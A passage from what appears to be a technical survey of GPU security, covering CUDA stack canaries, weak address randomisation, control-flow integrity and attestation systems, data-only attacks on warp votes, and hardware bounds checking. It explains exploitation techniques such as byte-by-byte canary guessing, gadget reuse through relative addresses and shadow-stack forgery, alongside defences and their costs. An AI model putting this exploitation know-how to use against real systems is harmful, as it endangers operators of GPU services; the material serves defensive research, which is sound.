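| Four | 2^32 + 2^24, about 4.3 billion | 500 days |
| All seven | 2^56, about 7.2 × 10^16 | 23 million years |

In the rows for two and four bytes, one number includes the canary's fixed zero byte, so it has fewer possible values than the others. The attacker must also be able to tell a failed request from a successful one, for example because the server returns an error.

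Forking servers have the same weakness on CPUs, but only some CPU programs are built this way, and their developers can choose a different design. In CUDA, the separation between host and device creates the same weakness in any program whose host keeps running after an error. A host that exits and restarts after a failed GPU kernel would get a new canary, making the bytes the attacker had already guessed useless. A host that only counted failures could still raise an alarm long before the 1,792nd failure.

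NVIDIA has tightened error handling, though not specifically for canaries, in its Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at the same time. According to NVIDIA, from CUDA 13.3 an operator can reserve some of the multiprocessors for each program, and after a fault the driver stops the faulty program's work and accepts no more from it. This might also stop repeated guessing of the canary value, but NVIDIA does not specify whether a failed canary check counts as such a fault.

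### Proposed repairs

Roels and colleagues recommend a new random canary for each GPU kernel that the host launches. An attacker could then no longer work out the canary one byte at a time over several launches, and would have to guess all seven bytes at once. After 1,792 attempts, the chance of success would be about one in 40 trillion. Leaks would also be harder to exploit, because the attacker would have to read the canary and use it during the same launch.

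They expect the repair to add negligible overhead because launching a GPU kernel is already slow, but they did not build or measure it. The repair may be harder to apply when the GPU starts work by itself. Since CUDA 12.0, a running kernel has been able to launch a prepared sequence of further kernels, and the host might not be involved when those kernels launch to supply new random values.

For the small buffers, Roels and colleagues suggest replacing the size rule with static analysis, in which the compiler examines the code without running it. The compiler would omit the canary only if it could prove that every memory access in the function was safe, which errs on the side of protection. But GPU code often computes an index from the thread's number and the input size, so many functions might be hard to prove safe. A rule like GCC's strong setting would be less precise but much easier to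 adopt.

Either change would add canaries to more functions. On CPUs, even a canary in every function adds little overhead, but the overhead may be higher on GPUs, where thousands of threads would each have to store and check a copy.

NVIDIA does not appear to have adopted either repair. Its feature list, which runs to CUDA 13.5, includes no change to canaries since their introduction in 12.6. According to the 13.4 manual, the compiler still selects high-risk functions by rule of thumb. Neither document gives the 40-byte threshold or explains when the canary changes, so NVIDIA could have altered either without announcing it. Repeating the tests on a current toolkit would show whether it has.

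### What even a perfect canary misses

Even an unguessable canary would detect only writes that overwrite it. On a CPU, an attacker can avoid it by exploiting a badly checked index, as in the University of Virginia's example. GPU code is especially prone to this error because each thread typically computes an index and writes to one position, instead of filling a buffer from start to end. On a GPU, a misdirected write in global memory can also bypass the canary by landing directly on a saved return address. A check on the return address itself, such as the one in Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard, could catch both kinds of write.

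The check also comes too late if the program uses the corrupted data before the function returns. In Miele's first test, the overflow replaced function pointers in the same stack frame, and the function called one of them as its last step before returning. With a canary, the program would still have jumped to a function the attacker chose before reaching the check.

CPU compilers reduce this risk by placing arrays next to the canary, so that an overflow moves away from the other local variables. NVIDIA's description of its option does not mention reordering variables. Reordering might not have helped in Miele's test anyway, because the function pointers were also in an array.

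An overflow can also damage a neighbouring variable and stop before it reaches the canary. Canaries do not protect the heap, global memory or function pointers stored elsewhere, as *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes in a review of CPU defences. On a GPU, these places hold much of what an attacker would want to change, including neural network weights and the function pointers in the quantum-circuit simulators that Santos-Grueiro attacked.

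### AMD and Intel GPUs

Intel's Fortran compiler has a similar check, which detects some overflows into the return address. Intel's *fstack-security-check*, a page in the compiler's guide, limits this option to host code, so it has no effect on the parts of a program that run on a GPU. The compiler also has a second canary option, compatible with GCC's. Intel's *fstack-protector* (2026) lists that option as off by default and does not mention device code. Both pages cover only Fortran, and Intel's C++ compiler might behave differently.

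It is unclear whether AMD's GPU compiler can add canaries. Roels and colleagues tested only an NVIDIA card and left GPUs from other manufacturers to future work.

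## Does address-space randomisation work on a GPU?

ASLR matters more on a GPU than on a CPU, but CUDA's implementation is weak. On a CPU, W^X stops injected code from running, and ASLR makes existing code hard to find. NVIDIA's GPUs execute data as code, so once an overflow has got past the canary, ASLR is the only remaining defence against both code injection and the reuse of existing code. Roels and colleagues call CUDA's ASLR "a mere nuisance for attackers" because it randomises at most 20 bits of an address, chooses them once for the life of the host process, and moves all code by the same amount.

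### What CUDA randomises

CUDA's runtime, the library through which a host program controls the GPU, picks the random bits for the address layout when the host process starts. Every GPU kernel the process launches uses that same layout. A server that handles each request with a new GPU kernel therefore uses the same addresses for all its users, possibly for weeks.

Roels and colleagues saw at most twenty bits of randomness, and only in certain addresses. Stack addresses may get far fewer. A generic instruction, which works on several kinds of memory, reaches a thread's stack through an address with a special prefix. Roels and colleagues found that this prefix is one byte long, so an attacker could try all 256 possible values in seconds. The prefix also differs between driver versions, and between an ordinary run and a run under NVIDIA's debugger, even with ASLR switched off. An attacker with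 a copy of the victim's software can learn most of these differences in advance, although they can look like randomisation to someone comparing two set-ups.

Randomisation also does little against an overflow that doesn't need an address. To change a neural network's weights, an out-of-bounds write only has to cover the distance from the buffer to the weights. If CUDA moves both together, that distance stays the same.

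### How long would 20 bits last?

A 64-bit Linux system gives its libraries about 28 random bits. *NetSpectre* (2018), a paper on attacking CPUs over a network, puts the figure for Linux at 30. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible positions, so 28 bits give 256 times as many as 20. At the 100 attempts per second assumed earlier for canaries, an attacker who has to guess all the bits at once would need these times on average:

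| Random bits | Possible positions | Average time if the layout stays the same | Average time if it changes after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (CUDA, at most) | 1.05 million | 1.5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 28 (Linux libraries) | 268 million | 16 days | 31 days |
| 30 (Linux, in *NetSpectre*) | 1.07 billion | 62 days | 124 days |

Changing the layout after each failure only doubles the average time an attacker needs to guess it. By PaX's formulas, an attacker who makes 1,048,576 attempts is certain to find a fixed 20-bit layout and has a 63% chance of finding one that changes after each failure. Eight more bits of randomness would help far more against this kind of guessing than frequent changes.

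A fixed layout is much weaker if the attacker can guess an address in pieces. Suppose a function keeps an absolute return address on its stack, no canary protects it, and the attacker can overwrite it one byte at a time. As with a canary, each failed GPU kernel rules out one value, so the attacker can find each byte before moving on to the next. Twenty consecutive random bits fill at most two whole bytes, with four bits left over, so guessing them takes no more than 256 + 256 + 16 = 528 attempts, or about five seconds at 100 attempts per second. If the layout changed after each failure, the attacker could not use what they had learned about the first byte when guessing the second.

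*Speculative Probing* (Göktaş, Razavi and colleagues, 2020) describes how attackers without a leak have worked out a program's layout on CPUs by probing its memory repeatedly and watching for crashes. A CUDA host that keeps running after a failed GPU kernel allows the repeated attempts this requires. Roels and colleagues conclude from this behaviour that guessing would work against CUDA's ASLR, but they report no timed search. A host that has to restart after a fault would draw a new layout, so the right-hand column of the table would apply.

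### One shift for all the code

Most attackers would rather learn an address than guess it, so the strength of ASLR depends partly on how much one leaked address reveals. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) distinguishes coarse-grained ASLR, which moves whole regions such as the code or the heap, from fine-grained ASLR, which also shuffles the functions and variables inside them. Operating systems use the coarse kind, but they usually move a program and each of its libraries separately, so a leaked address in one library reveals little about another. Roels and colleagues found that CUDA shifts all code pages by the same amount, so one leaked code address can reveal where the rest of the code is.

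Suppose a function starts at position 1,000 in the code and a gadget lies at position 1,640. ASLR adds the same secret shift, S, to both, so their addresses are S + 1,000 and S + 1,640. Anyone can look up the original positions by installing the same CUDA version. An attacker who sees the function's address can therefore subtract 1,000 to get S, then calculate the address of every gadget in the program and its libraries.

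Often, the attacker does not need to know the random shift S. On CPUs, return addresses and function pointers in memory are normally absolute. CUDA programs compiled without debugging information often use relative addresses instead, which give the distance to the target from another point in the code. If that point is at position 400, the program uses the value 600 to reach a function at 1,000, and the attacker can write 1,240 to reach a gadget at 1,640. S moves all these positions equally, so the distances stay the same however many random bits S has. Released software usually leaves out debugging information, so the programs attackers are most likely to encounter often have this weakness.

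Relative addresses do not cover everything. To work out where their gadgets were and to use local memory, Roels and colleagues still needed some bytes that they could not know in advance. They identified two ways to leak them:

- A buffer over-read can disclose part of the loaded program. NVIDIA's GPUs keep code in global memory alongside data, and some instructions, such as calls, contain the missing bytes once the program is running.
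- The driver keeps a table of function pointers in constant memory. It resembles the table that CPU programs use to find library functions, and a leaked entry reveals where the runtime library is.

Either leak requires a bug that returns memory contents to the attacker. An inference server sends back what its GPU kernel computed, so an over-read could put those contents into an ordinary reply. The attacker then has until the server restarts to prepare the second request, because the layout does not change before then. The same over-read might also expose the canary, which also stays the same until the restart.

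On CPUs, attackers have also found the shift without reading any secret from memory, by using side channels, in which the processor's timing or other physical behaviour reveals information. *Oreo* (2024) notes that attacks on the macOS kernel in 2017 and the Linux kernel in 2022 got around ASLR this way. *NetSpectre* shows that a suitable flaw in a server can cut the search through 30 random bits from about a billion checks to 30. On the GPU, Roels and colleagues did not need a side channel because ordinary memory leaks were enough.

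### Does the library's code move?

Researchers disagree about whether CUDA randomises the addresses of all code. Guo and colleagues found the driver's library at a fixed address even with ASLR switched on. According to Roels and colleagues, *Mind Control* also reported that ASLR did not move code pages. Roels and colleagues themselves found that ASLR did move code pages, including the driver's.

Roels and colleagues took their complete set of gadgets from this library. If the library is always at the same address, an attacker can prepare the whole gadget chain in advance, and ASLR offers no protection against code reuse, even if it randomises every other address. If the library moves, the attacker has to leak or guess the shift, or find a relative address to overwrite.

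The three teams used different hardware and software:

| Study | GPUs | Software | Did library code move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind Control (2021) | GTX 950 and GTX 1050 | 2021 or earlier | No |
| Guo and colleagues (2024) | Five cards, from Volta to Ada Lovelace | Drivers from July 2021 to March 2024 | No |
| Roels and colleagues (2025) | Quadro T400 (Turing) | Driver 560.35.05, CUDA 12.6 | Yes |

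The driver is a more likely explanation than a difference between GPU generations, because Guo and colleagues also tested a Turing card. Roels and colleagues used a newer driver than any in the earlier studies, and NVIDIA can change the runtime software that manages the layout whenever it issues a release. CUDA 12.6 introduced canaries for device code, so NVIDIA was working on defences of this kind at about that time. Running the same test on one card with an old and a new driver would settle the matter, but nobody has reported doing so.

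A difference in method could also contribute. Debuggers on Linux commonly switch off ASLR for the program they examine, and Roels and colleagues found that some GPU addresses change under NVIDIA's debugger even when ASLR is off. With identical software, a library could therefore seem fixed in one experiment and random in another. A sound test would start the same program many times, outside a debugger, and compare the addresses.

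Guo has since returned to the subject as senior author, with new co-authors. *Demystifying and Exploiting ASLR on NVIDIA GPUs* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is devoted entirely to it. The paper won a Distinguished Paper award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, according to the University of Rochester's *Yanan Guo Receives Distinguished Paper Award At Computer Security Conference* (2026). Santos-Grueiro cites it among recent work that undermines the idea that code on a GPU is isolated or of little interest to attackers. Roels and colleagues' figures come from one card and one driver, so where the two studies differ, Zhu and colleagues' newer, more specialised study should carry more weight.

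### Virtual GPUs

ASLR may not work at all under vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. Guo and colleagues enabled ASLR on their image server, which ran on a virtualised A100, but the addresses were not random, so their attack could find the library's code and the network's weights without an address leak.

That result comes from one type of card, with drivers no newer than March 2024. Roels and colleagues ran all their experiments on a physical card in an ordinary Linux computer, so the results do not show whether the change they found in library addresses also applied to virtual GPUs. The change would matter more on virtual GPUs than on a desktop computer, because cloud servers routinely process input from strangers.

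An operator can easily check whether addresses change between runs by starting a test program several times in the virtual machine and having it print the addresses of a few functions and buffers. This would expose a randomisation setting that has no effect, but it would not show that the layout is hard to guess.

The vGPU software has also had a flaw that could help attackers get around ASLR. The security company Vicarius (2021) lists it as CVE-2021-1087, dated 29 April 2021. The flaw was in the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs alongside the hypervisor, outside the customers' virtual machines. An attacker could retrieve information from it that might reveal the memory layout. The flaw affected 12.x versions before 12.2, 11.x versions before 11.4 and 8.x versions before 8.7.

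The severity score is 5.5 out of 10, or medium. It is based on an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the system and needs no help from another user. The attacker could read confidential information but not change data or interrupt the service. A leaked memory layout does no damage alone, but it can make a second bug much easier to exploit.

Vicarius does not specify whose layout leaked. The manager runs on the host's CPU, so the information probably concerned host software and not the addresses that CUDA chooses on the GPU. If so, the flaw shows that the host is exposed to its virtual machines, but it is not evidence against CUDA's own ASLR. GPU code can also threaten the host's ASLR. *GHost in the SHELL* (Roh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a bypass from a GPU that shared the host's memory through HMM.

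### What would better randomisation cost?

The simplest improvement would be to randomise more bits. Generic instructions use 49-bit addresses, which in principle leave room for more than 20 random bits, though large memory pages and the need to keep regions apart take up some of that room. Going from 20 random bits to 28 would increase the time needed to guess an address from an hour and a half to about two weeks, but it would not help against attacks that use leaked or relative addresses.

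Fine-grained randomisation would at least partly deal with both. Suppose the runtime library had 100 functions of equal size, CUDA shuffled them at each process start, and an attack needed gadgets from three of them. The attacker would face 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 possible arrangements of those three, almost as many as the 20 random bits provide today. A leaked pointer would reveal the position of only one function, and the distances between functions would no longer be the same on every machine.

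The benefit would shrink if the shuffled layout stayed the same after a crash, because an attacker who could test the three gadgets separately would need at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 attempts. Göktaş and colleagues point out that attackers also defeat fine-grained schemes with leaks, and a large enough over-read of the code would reveal the whole layout.

There are no published measurements of the overhead of shuffling functions on a GPU. The driver would have to correct every reference from one function to another each time it loaded a program. For code that arrives as PTX, it could do this while compiling to SASS on the user's machine, which already takes time. For code already compiled to SASS, it would need a list of the places to correct, and only NVIDIA could add one to its closed libraries. Shuffling might also slow the code by changing which functions share the instruction cache.

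Randomising the address layout at every GPU kernel launch would defeat piecewise guessing and make a leaked address useful for only one launch. Roels and colleagues expect a new canary at each launch to add almost no overhead, but that estimate does not apply to ASLR. Replacing a canary changes one value in constant memory, while changing the layout requires updating page tables and discarding the GPU's cached address translations. A new layout could also break correct programs. Host code keeps the addresses of its device buffers between launches, and programs such as the quantum-circuit simulators SV-Sim and DM-Sim store function pointers in device memory. These addresses would be wrong after the layout changed. Other GPU kernels from the same process may also be running during the change, with old addresses in their registers.

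CUDA could instead make the shift harder to leak. *Oreo* does this on CPUs by changing both software and hardware to restrict how a program uses the shift, so that fewer operations can leak it. On a GPU, a first step would be to prevent ordinary load instructions from reading code pages, which would close the first of the two leaks that Roels and colleagues found. This would probably need new hardware, as an execute bit would.

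Operators can get part of the benefit now by restarting the host process whenever a GPU kernel fails unexpectedly. Each restart produces a new layout and a new canary, and the policy adds no overhead while the service is working normally. It gives an attacker an easy way to interrupt the service, since a large model may take some time to reload, but it also makes guessing very slow. If each restart took ten seconds, an attacker guessing 20 bits at once would need about a million crashes on average, which would take about four months.

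## Can control-flow integrity be enforced on GPU code?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks where each jump or return will go before it happens, so it can catch a hijack that has got past the canary and ASLR. Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard, published in June 2026, seems to be the first system to enforce CFI on compiled CUDA programs. In tests, it stopped every corrupted jump it could check. But it cannot check every jump, its most widely applicable version makes programs take nine or ten times as long to run, and some attacks do damage without corrupting a jump.

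### Why CPU-style CFI does not carry over

CPU compilers usually add control-flow integrity (CFI) checks when compiling from source, but much GPU code arrives as compiled SASS, NVIDIA's machine code, in closed libraries that only NVIDIA can recompile.

Control-flow rules derived from source code may not fit the SASS, because only the SASS shows whether the compiler has inlined a function, kept its return address in a register or saved it to local memory. Closed binaries may also lack the information that links an indirect jump to its legitimate targets.

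The 32 threads of a warp execute the same return instruction, but each has its own registers and stack, so they may return to different places. If only one thread were checked, an attacker could hijack another undetected. WarpGuard therefore checks each active thread separately and ignores threads that are inactive for that instruction. In one test, it detected the hijacking of a single thread in a warp whose threads had taken different paths.

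### From machine code to a check

When a program loads its GPU code, WarpGuard disassembles the SASS with NVIDIA's tools and lists every instruction that affects control flow. Santos-Grueiro ran it on 77 compiled artifacts and found 51,621 such instructions, of which only 1,343 were returns and 160 were indirect calls or jumps. The others, such as branches with a fixed target, need no target check as long as nobody can alter the code. WarpGuard ties the resulting rules to a hash of the binary, so they cannot be applied to a different version by mistake.

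To protect returns, WarpGuard keeps a shadow stack for each thread, with one record per call, so a function can return only to the site of that particular call.

WarpGuard builds a set of permitted targets for each indirect call and jump, using the binary's metadata and tables of function pointers. It recovered 154 of these sets and failed to recover 15. Calls and jumps without a recovered set are marked as unprotected instead of being allowed any target, and an operator can then refuse to run the program or accept the risk.

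The recovered sets are small, with a median of one target and a maximum of ten. But in a more detailed count, 45 entries allow more than one target, which leaves an attacker 94 legal alternatives to the intended ones. In the quantum-circuit simulators SV-Sim and DM-Sim, for example, WarpGuard recovered a family of 38 legitimate targets for the function pointers that Santos-Grueiro attacked. It stopped the program because the substituted function was outside that family. An attacker who swapped one legitimate quantum operation for another would pass the check, and the simulation would give a wrong answer.

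If a check fails, WarpGuard stops the GPU kernel before the jump. The host can then discard the results and reset its connection to the GPU. An attacker can still interrupt the service by making a check fail, as with a stack canary.

Santos-Grueiro ran attacks with and without WarpGuard. Without it, the attacks reached the code the attacker had chosen. WarpGuard recorded the violation when set only to record, and prevented the jump when set to stop the program. It also let all 13 harmless programs in the controlled tests run normally. Most tests ran on one RTX 4070 laptop GPU, but a smaller set of attacks gave the same result on Turing, Ampere and Hopper cards.

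### Forging a shadow copy

NVIDIA's GPUs lack the shadow-stack pages that recent Intel and AMD processors have, so WarpGuard's records can end up in ordinary device memory, where an out-of-bounds write might reach them.

A plain shadow stack compares two copies of a function's return address. Suppose the correct address is 500 and an attacker wants the function to return to 900. If the attacker changes only the ordinary copy, the two no longer match and the check fails, but writing 900 to both copies gets past it. Santos-Grueiro built a plain shadow stack as a baseline and showed that this forgery works.

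WarpGuard prevents it by adding a token to each record:

token = MAC(key; return address, call site, call depth, thread number)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that nobody can compute without the key, so the attacker cannot calculate the token that a record containing 900 needs. Copying a valid record from another thread also fails, because the thread number is part of the calculation. Some configurations also include a launch number or a counter, so the attacker cannot reuse an old record from the same thread.

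The token should also resist the byte-by-byte guessing that weakens CUDA's canaries. If an attacker changes the return address from 500 to 900, the whole old token becomes wrong. The attacker must then guess the entire new token at once, because getting a single byte right produces no signal.

All this depends on keeping the key secret. WarpGuard passes the key to its checks separately from the program's data, but current GPUs have no protected hardware store for it. Santos-Grueiro assumes that an attacker who can corrupt device memory still cannot read the key. That is a strong assumption, because Roels and colleagues found ways to leak information from both code and constant memory. The return check needs a secret on today's GPUs, although CFI on a CPU can work without one.

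### How much memory does a shadow stack need?

Every thread needs its own shadow stack, and a GPU has a great many threads. Take a large GPU with 132 multiprocessors, each holding 2,048 threads, for a total of 270,336. Assume that calls go at most 16 levels deep, and that each record uses 8 bytes for the return address, 4 for the call site, 4 for the depth and 8 for the token:

| Contents of each record | Bytes per record | Bytes per thread | For one multiprocessor | For the whole GPU |
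|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return address only | 8 | 128 | 256 KB | 35 MB |
| All four fields | 24 | 384 | 768 KB | 104 MB |

On a card with 80 GB of memory, 104 MB is just over 0.1% of the total, but the records would not fit on the chip. *CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Volta-generation GPU with 96 KB of shared memory per multiprocessor, an eighth of what the full records would need. The records would have to go in device memory, where each call by a full warp would write 32 × 24 = 768 bytes. The shadow stack that *PIMROP* sketches for UPMEM's in-memory DPU, which runs at most 24 threads, needs only 2,304 bytes.

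WarpGuard may need much more memory than the table suggests because it numbers every thread in a launch, including those that have not started or have already finished. At 384 bytes per thread, a launch of 10 million threads would need 3.8 GB. WarpGuard sets a limit in advance and stops the program if a launch exceeds it. Reusing the space of finished threads would keep the total near 104 MB, but the checks would then have to track which thread owned each slot.

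Hardware could protect the records without a key. *CAMI* proposes adding an owner to each page-table entry for local memory, so that the GPU blocks any access by another thread. This would stop an overflow in one thread from changing another thread's stack, but it would not protect a shadow stack by itself, because a thread could still overwrite its own records. Ownership also applies to whole pages, so even with small 4 KB pages, giving 270,336 threads one page each would take 1.1 GB. A GPU version of Intel's approach, in which only calls and returns can write to the shadow stack, would be more suitable.

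### What the checks cost

The most widely applicable version of WarpGuard uses NVBit, a tool that inserts instructions into SASS as the program runs. This version added 800% to 928% to the running time of protected workloads that lasted at least 50 milliseconds. At that rate, a one-second job would take nine to ten seconds, which few production services could accept.

Almost all of this overhead comes from NVBit, which has to leave the program's code and call a separate function for each check. After accounting for those calls, Santos-Grueiro found that the record keeping, the token calculation and the stopping mechanism each added less than 1.3%.

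A second version avoids the calls by patching the checks into the SASS before the program loads. Each patch is for one exact sequence of machine code and has rules for which registers the check may use. WarpGuard does not apply the patch if anything differs. In two short test programs, NVBit made the code 99 times slower, while the patched code ran in about a quarter of the unprotected time. Added checks should not make a program faster, so Santos-Grueiro treats this result only as evidence that patching removed the overhead of the calls. The slowdown for a large patched application is unknown.

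The patches also cover far less code. They work only on Ada Lovelace GPUs, and in a trial on 59 real compiled GPU files, they protected 374 places in 17 of the files. Three of the patched programs ran and produced the same output as before. NVIDIA could add the checks more easily in its own compiler, which already decides where to put return addresses and which registers are free.

### When the code itself can change

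Santos-Grueiro assumes that an attacker cannot overwrite WarpGuard's checks, but Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's code pages are writable. WarpGuard would still stop a return into code injected in a data buffer, because the address would not match WarpGuard's record. A stray write to a code page is more dangerous because it could remove a check or change a branch that WarpGuard treats as fixed.

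*GPUBreach* (2026) describes attacks based on Rowhammer, in which repeated accesses to one row of a memory chip flip bits in nearby rows. In one attack, altering a single branch in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library reduced the accuracy of many different machine-learning models. Running time changed by less than 6.6%, and users could not inspect the altered code on the GPU. CFI would not detect this attack, because the program still followed its altered instructions. Making code pages read-only would not prevent the bit flips, because they occur in the memory chips themselves.

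### Reporting the path to a verifier

A second system, WarpGuard, is designed to report attacks instead of blocking them. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, presented it in *WarpGuard: Towards Control-Flow Attestation* (July 2026). The system records the path a program takes on both the CPU and the GPU and sends the record to a verifier, which compares it with the program's permitted paths. In their example, the verifier is a robot's safety monitor, which can stop the motors if it detects a problem.

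Recording every GPU thread's path separately would produce far too much data. Active threads in a warp follow the same path until they diverge, so one thread writes a 16-byte entry for all of them. If they split into groups, each group writes its own entries. This can reduce the data by a factor of up to 32 without losing any paths.

The system also covers GPU kernel launches from the CPU. An attacker could leave every program intact but make the robot run a different, legitimate neural network that rarely reports obstacles. An attacker could also change the number of threads, which alters the calculation in many GPU kernels. To catch both attacks, the system gives each launch point in the CPU code a list of permitted GPU kernels and thread counts.

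The researchers repeated Guo and colleagues' return-address attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. An overflow made one function return into another that should never have run. The verifier detected the attack because no permitted path led from the first function's return to the second function. The second function's presence in the record was not suspicious in itself, since it was part of the known program.

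This test used the start of a function as its target, but attacks that reuse code often jump into the middle of one. The system writes an entry only at the start of each block of instructions, so some gadgets might run without leaving one. The verifier also accepts a return to any known caller of a function, so it would miss some redirected returns that Santos-Grueiro's per-call records would catch.

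An attacker with control of a GPU kernel might also erase entries before the CPU reads them, because the buffer is in memory that the kernel can write to. Sending the entries more often gives the attacker less time to do this but does not prevent it. The prototype is also incomplete, because it collects the CPU's path without checking it and needs a person to inspect the list of launches.

Lindenmeier and colleagues measured the slowdown on eight neural networks:

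| What the system records on the GPU | Smallest slowdown | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The start of every block of instructions | 15.5 times | 120 times |
| The start of every function | 1.9 times | 6.9 times |

With the lighter setting, the image classifier ResNet-50 still handled 82 requests per second, which is probably enough for some robots. But this setting records nothing between function starts, so gadgets are even easier to miss.

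Performance counters allow monitoring with less overhead. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted events such as executed instructions and memory accesses, and compared the totals with those from trusted runs. Under controlled conditions, the software detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as zero. The paper estimates that a version built into the GPU would slow programs by 4.6% on average. The counters can reveal unusual activity but not the exact path a program takes, so an attack that barely changes the amount of work could go unnoticed. Operators often disable access to these counters because an attacker can use them to spy on other programs.

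### Attacks that leave every jump legal

CFI and attestation check for wrong paths through the code. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reviews attacks that evade these checks by changing only the data a program uses to make decisions, such as a user's identity or a configuration setting. On a GPU, an out-of-bounds write to a neural network's weights is one such attack. *GPUHammer* (2025) studies Rowhammer as another way to tamper with a victim's data in GPU memory, on GPUs with error correction switched off.

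Lindenmeier and colleagues left data-only attacks on the GPU out of scope because they knew of no practical demonstration. A month earlier, *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) had demonstrated many such attacks against decisions that the threads of a warp make together.

Some CUDA instructions let threads make a decision together. A vote, for example, checks whether all threads agree and returns the result to each of them. A program might have each thread check one record in a batch and accept the batch only if every record is valid. A 32-bit mask in memory determines which threads count, because the last batch may have fewer than 32 records. If thread 5 finds an invalid record, the vote should fail. But if an attacker changes thread 5's bit in the mask from 1 to 0, the program ignores that thread's result and accepts the batch. All 32 threads still execute the same vote at the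 same place in the code, and the new mask is valid.

Santos-Grueiro describes four variations:

| What the attacker changes | How it affects the decision |
|---|---|
| Which threads count | The vote leaves out a thread that would have objected |
| What a thread contributes | An invalid item counts as valid, or adds to a total |
| Which thread represents the group | The other threads copy a value from the wrong thread |
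| The data between the check and its use | The program approves one set of data and acts on another |

An attacker can use a memory bug to make these changes, but may not need one. Some programs might accept the mask or the leading thread's number as part of a request, or reuse an old value that no longer matches the data.

In all 102 of Santos-Grueiro's main test cases, the altered data made the program's result differ from a trusted calculation. One group of tests imitated a retrieval service that admits items with a high enough score. The altered mask included a thread's contribution that should have been excluded, which raised an item's score from 0.50 to 2.48 and got it admitted. The service accepted 12 of 16 invalid requests that an attacker could influence. NVIDIA's memory checker, Compute Sanitizer, reported no errors in 21 checks of such attacks.

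Santos-Grueiro wrote most of the test programs to contain this weakness, so the 102 cases do not show how common it is. A search of eight public CUDA projects found 264 places that might deserve a closer look. A manual review of 100 of them found 45 that matched the pattern, but a match does not prove a vulnerability. In one case, a public programming interface accepted a bad value and returned a wrong result, and Santos-Grueiro has reported it to the developers.

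The proposed defence recalculates the important data just before the decision. In the batch example, each thread can use its own number and the batch size to work out whether it should count, without trusting the stored mask. This restored the correct result in all 102 cases. It had almost no effect on running time when the calculation was simple, but slowed one test by 228% because each thread had to repeat 1,024 rounds of validation. A programmer must also identify each decision that needs protection and a trustworthy source for its data, since no tool can infer from the SASS which threads ought to count.

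Detecting the out-of-bounds write itself would protect masks and weights as well as return addresses. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 13% for a system that detects memory corruption on NVIDIA GPUs. Such a system would not help when a misleading mask arrives in an ordinary request, because the program then makes no invalid memory access.

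## Can bounds checks and memory tags stop the bugs themselves?

Bounds checks and memory tags are meant to stop out-of-bounds accesses, rather than limit what an attacker can do with them. Researchers have designed GPU hardware that does this with slowdowns of 8% or less on average in simulation, but no vendor appears to have built it. Today's GPUs have to rely on software tools. The one NVIDIA distributes is far too slow for production, and it missed seven-eighths of the errors in a recent set of tests.

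### How to recognise an illegal access

An address alone does not show whether an access is legal, because the same address may be valid for one pointer and invalid for another. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, tested which out-of-bounds writes an ordinary NVIDIA GPU stops. They created two buffers, A and B, each holding 16 four-byte integers, with B starting 512 bytes after the start of A. A write just past the end of A fell into the unused gap and had no effect. A write to index 128 of A, 512 bytes from its start, landed in B. The GPU stopped the program only when a write crossed a 2 MB boundary, probably because it protects memory in pages of that size.

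The main designs would treat the two smaller errors differently:

| Design | What it checks | Write to index 16, in the gap | Write to index 128, in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard zones | Whether the address lies in a forbidden area around a buffer | Caught | Missed |
| Table of bounds | Whether the address lies inside the buffer that the pointer belongs to | Caught | Caught |
| Bounds in the pointer | The same, using a rounded-up size stored in the pointer | Allowed, if the gap counts as padding | Caught |
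| Memory tags | Whether a tag in the pointer matches a tag on the memory | Caught, if the gap has a different tag | Caught, unless A and B share a tag |

Guard zones resemble the canaries that Erb, Collins and Greathouse placed around buffers in 2017. Some tools that use guard zones check the address of every access instead of looking for damage now and then, so they catch reads as well as writes. They still miss an access that jumps over the zone into another buffer. *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) cites a Microsoft report that attributes almost a third of memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++ to such jumps.

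Memory tags catch many of these jumps, but not all. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (2025) describes Arm's version for CPUs, which puts a four-bit tag on every 16 bytes of memory. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a program with more than 16 buffers has to give some of them the same tag. All four designs usually work with whole buffers, so they miss an overflow from one field of a structure into the next.

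### One access through GPUShield

GPUShield, designed by Lee and colleagues, uses a table of bounds. Suppose buffer A starts at address 10,240 and has room for 16 integers, or 64 bytes, but a programmer launches a full warp of 32 threads and each thread writes one integer.

1. When the host launches the GPU kernel, the driver gives A a random 14-bit ID, say 968, and records A's start and size in entry 968 of the table. It encrypts the ID and puts the result in the top bits of the pointer to A, which addresses do not use.
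2. Each thread adds its own offset to the pointer. This leaves the top bits unchanged, so all 32 addresses still contain A's encrypted ID.
3. When the warp executes the write, a new hardware unit decrypts the ID and looks up A's bounds. It tries a four-entry cache first, then a 64-entry cache, and finally the table in device memory.
4. Meanwhile, the unit finds the lowest and highest addresses that the warp wants to use. The threads' integers occupy bytes 10,240 to 10,367.
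5. A ends at byte 10,303, so the check fails. The GPU raises a fault if it can stop at the exact instruction. Otherwise it discards the write, logs the error and reports it to the host. A failed read returns zero.

Encryption prevents an attacker from replacing A's ID with B's to pass the check. The driver chooses a new key for every launch, as Roels and colleagues recommend for CUDA's canaries. It also blocks ordinary instructions from accessing the table.

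The compiler can remove checks that it proves unnecessary. This eliminated all the run-time checks in one benchmark and about half in two others. It helps less in graph programs, where a value read from memory often determines the next address.

GPUShield would block attacks that start by overflowing a buffer the host allocated. But it treats the whole device heap as one buffer, does not cover shared memory, and guarantees only that threads' stacks are separate from each other. So it might have missed the bug that Guo and colleagues planted in their image server, which caused an overflow within one thread's stack.

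### Three ways to cut the cost

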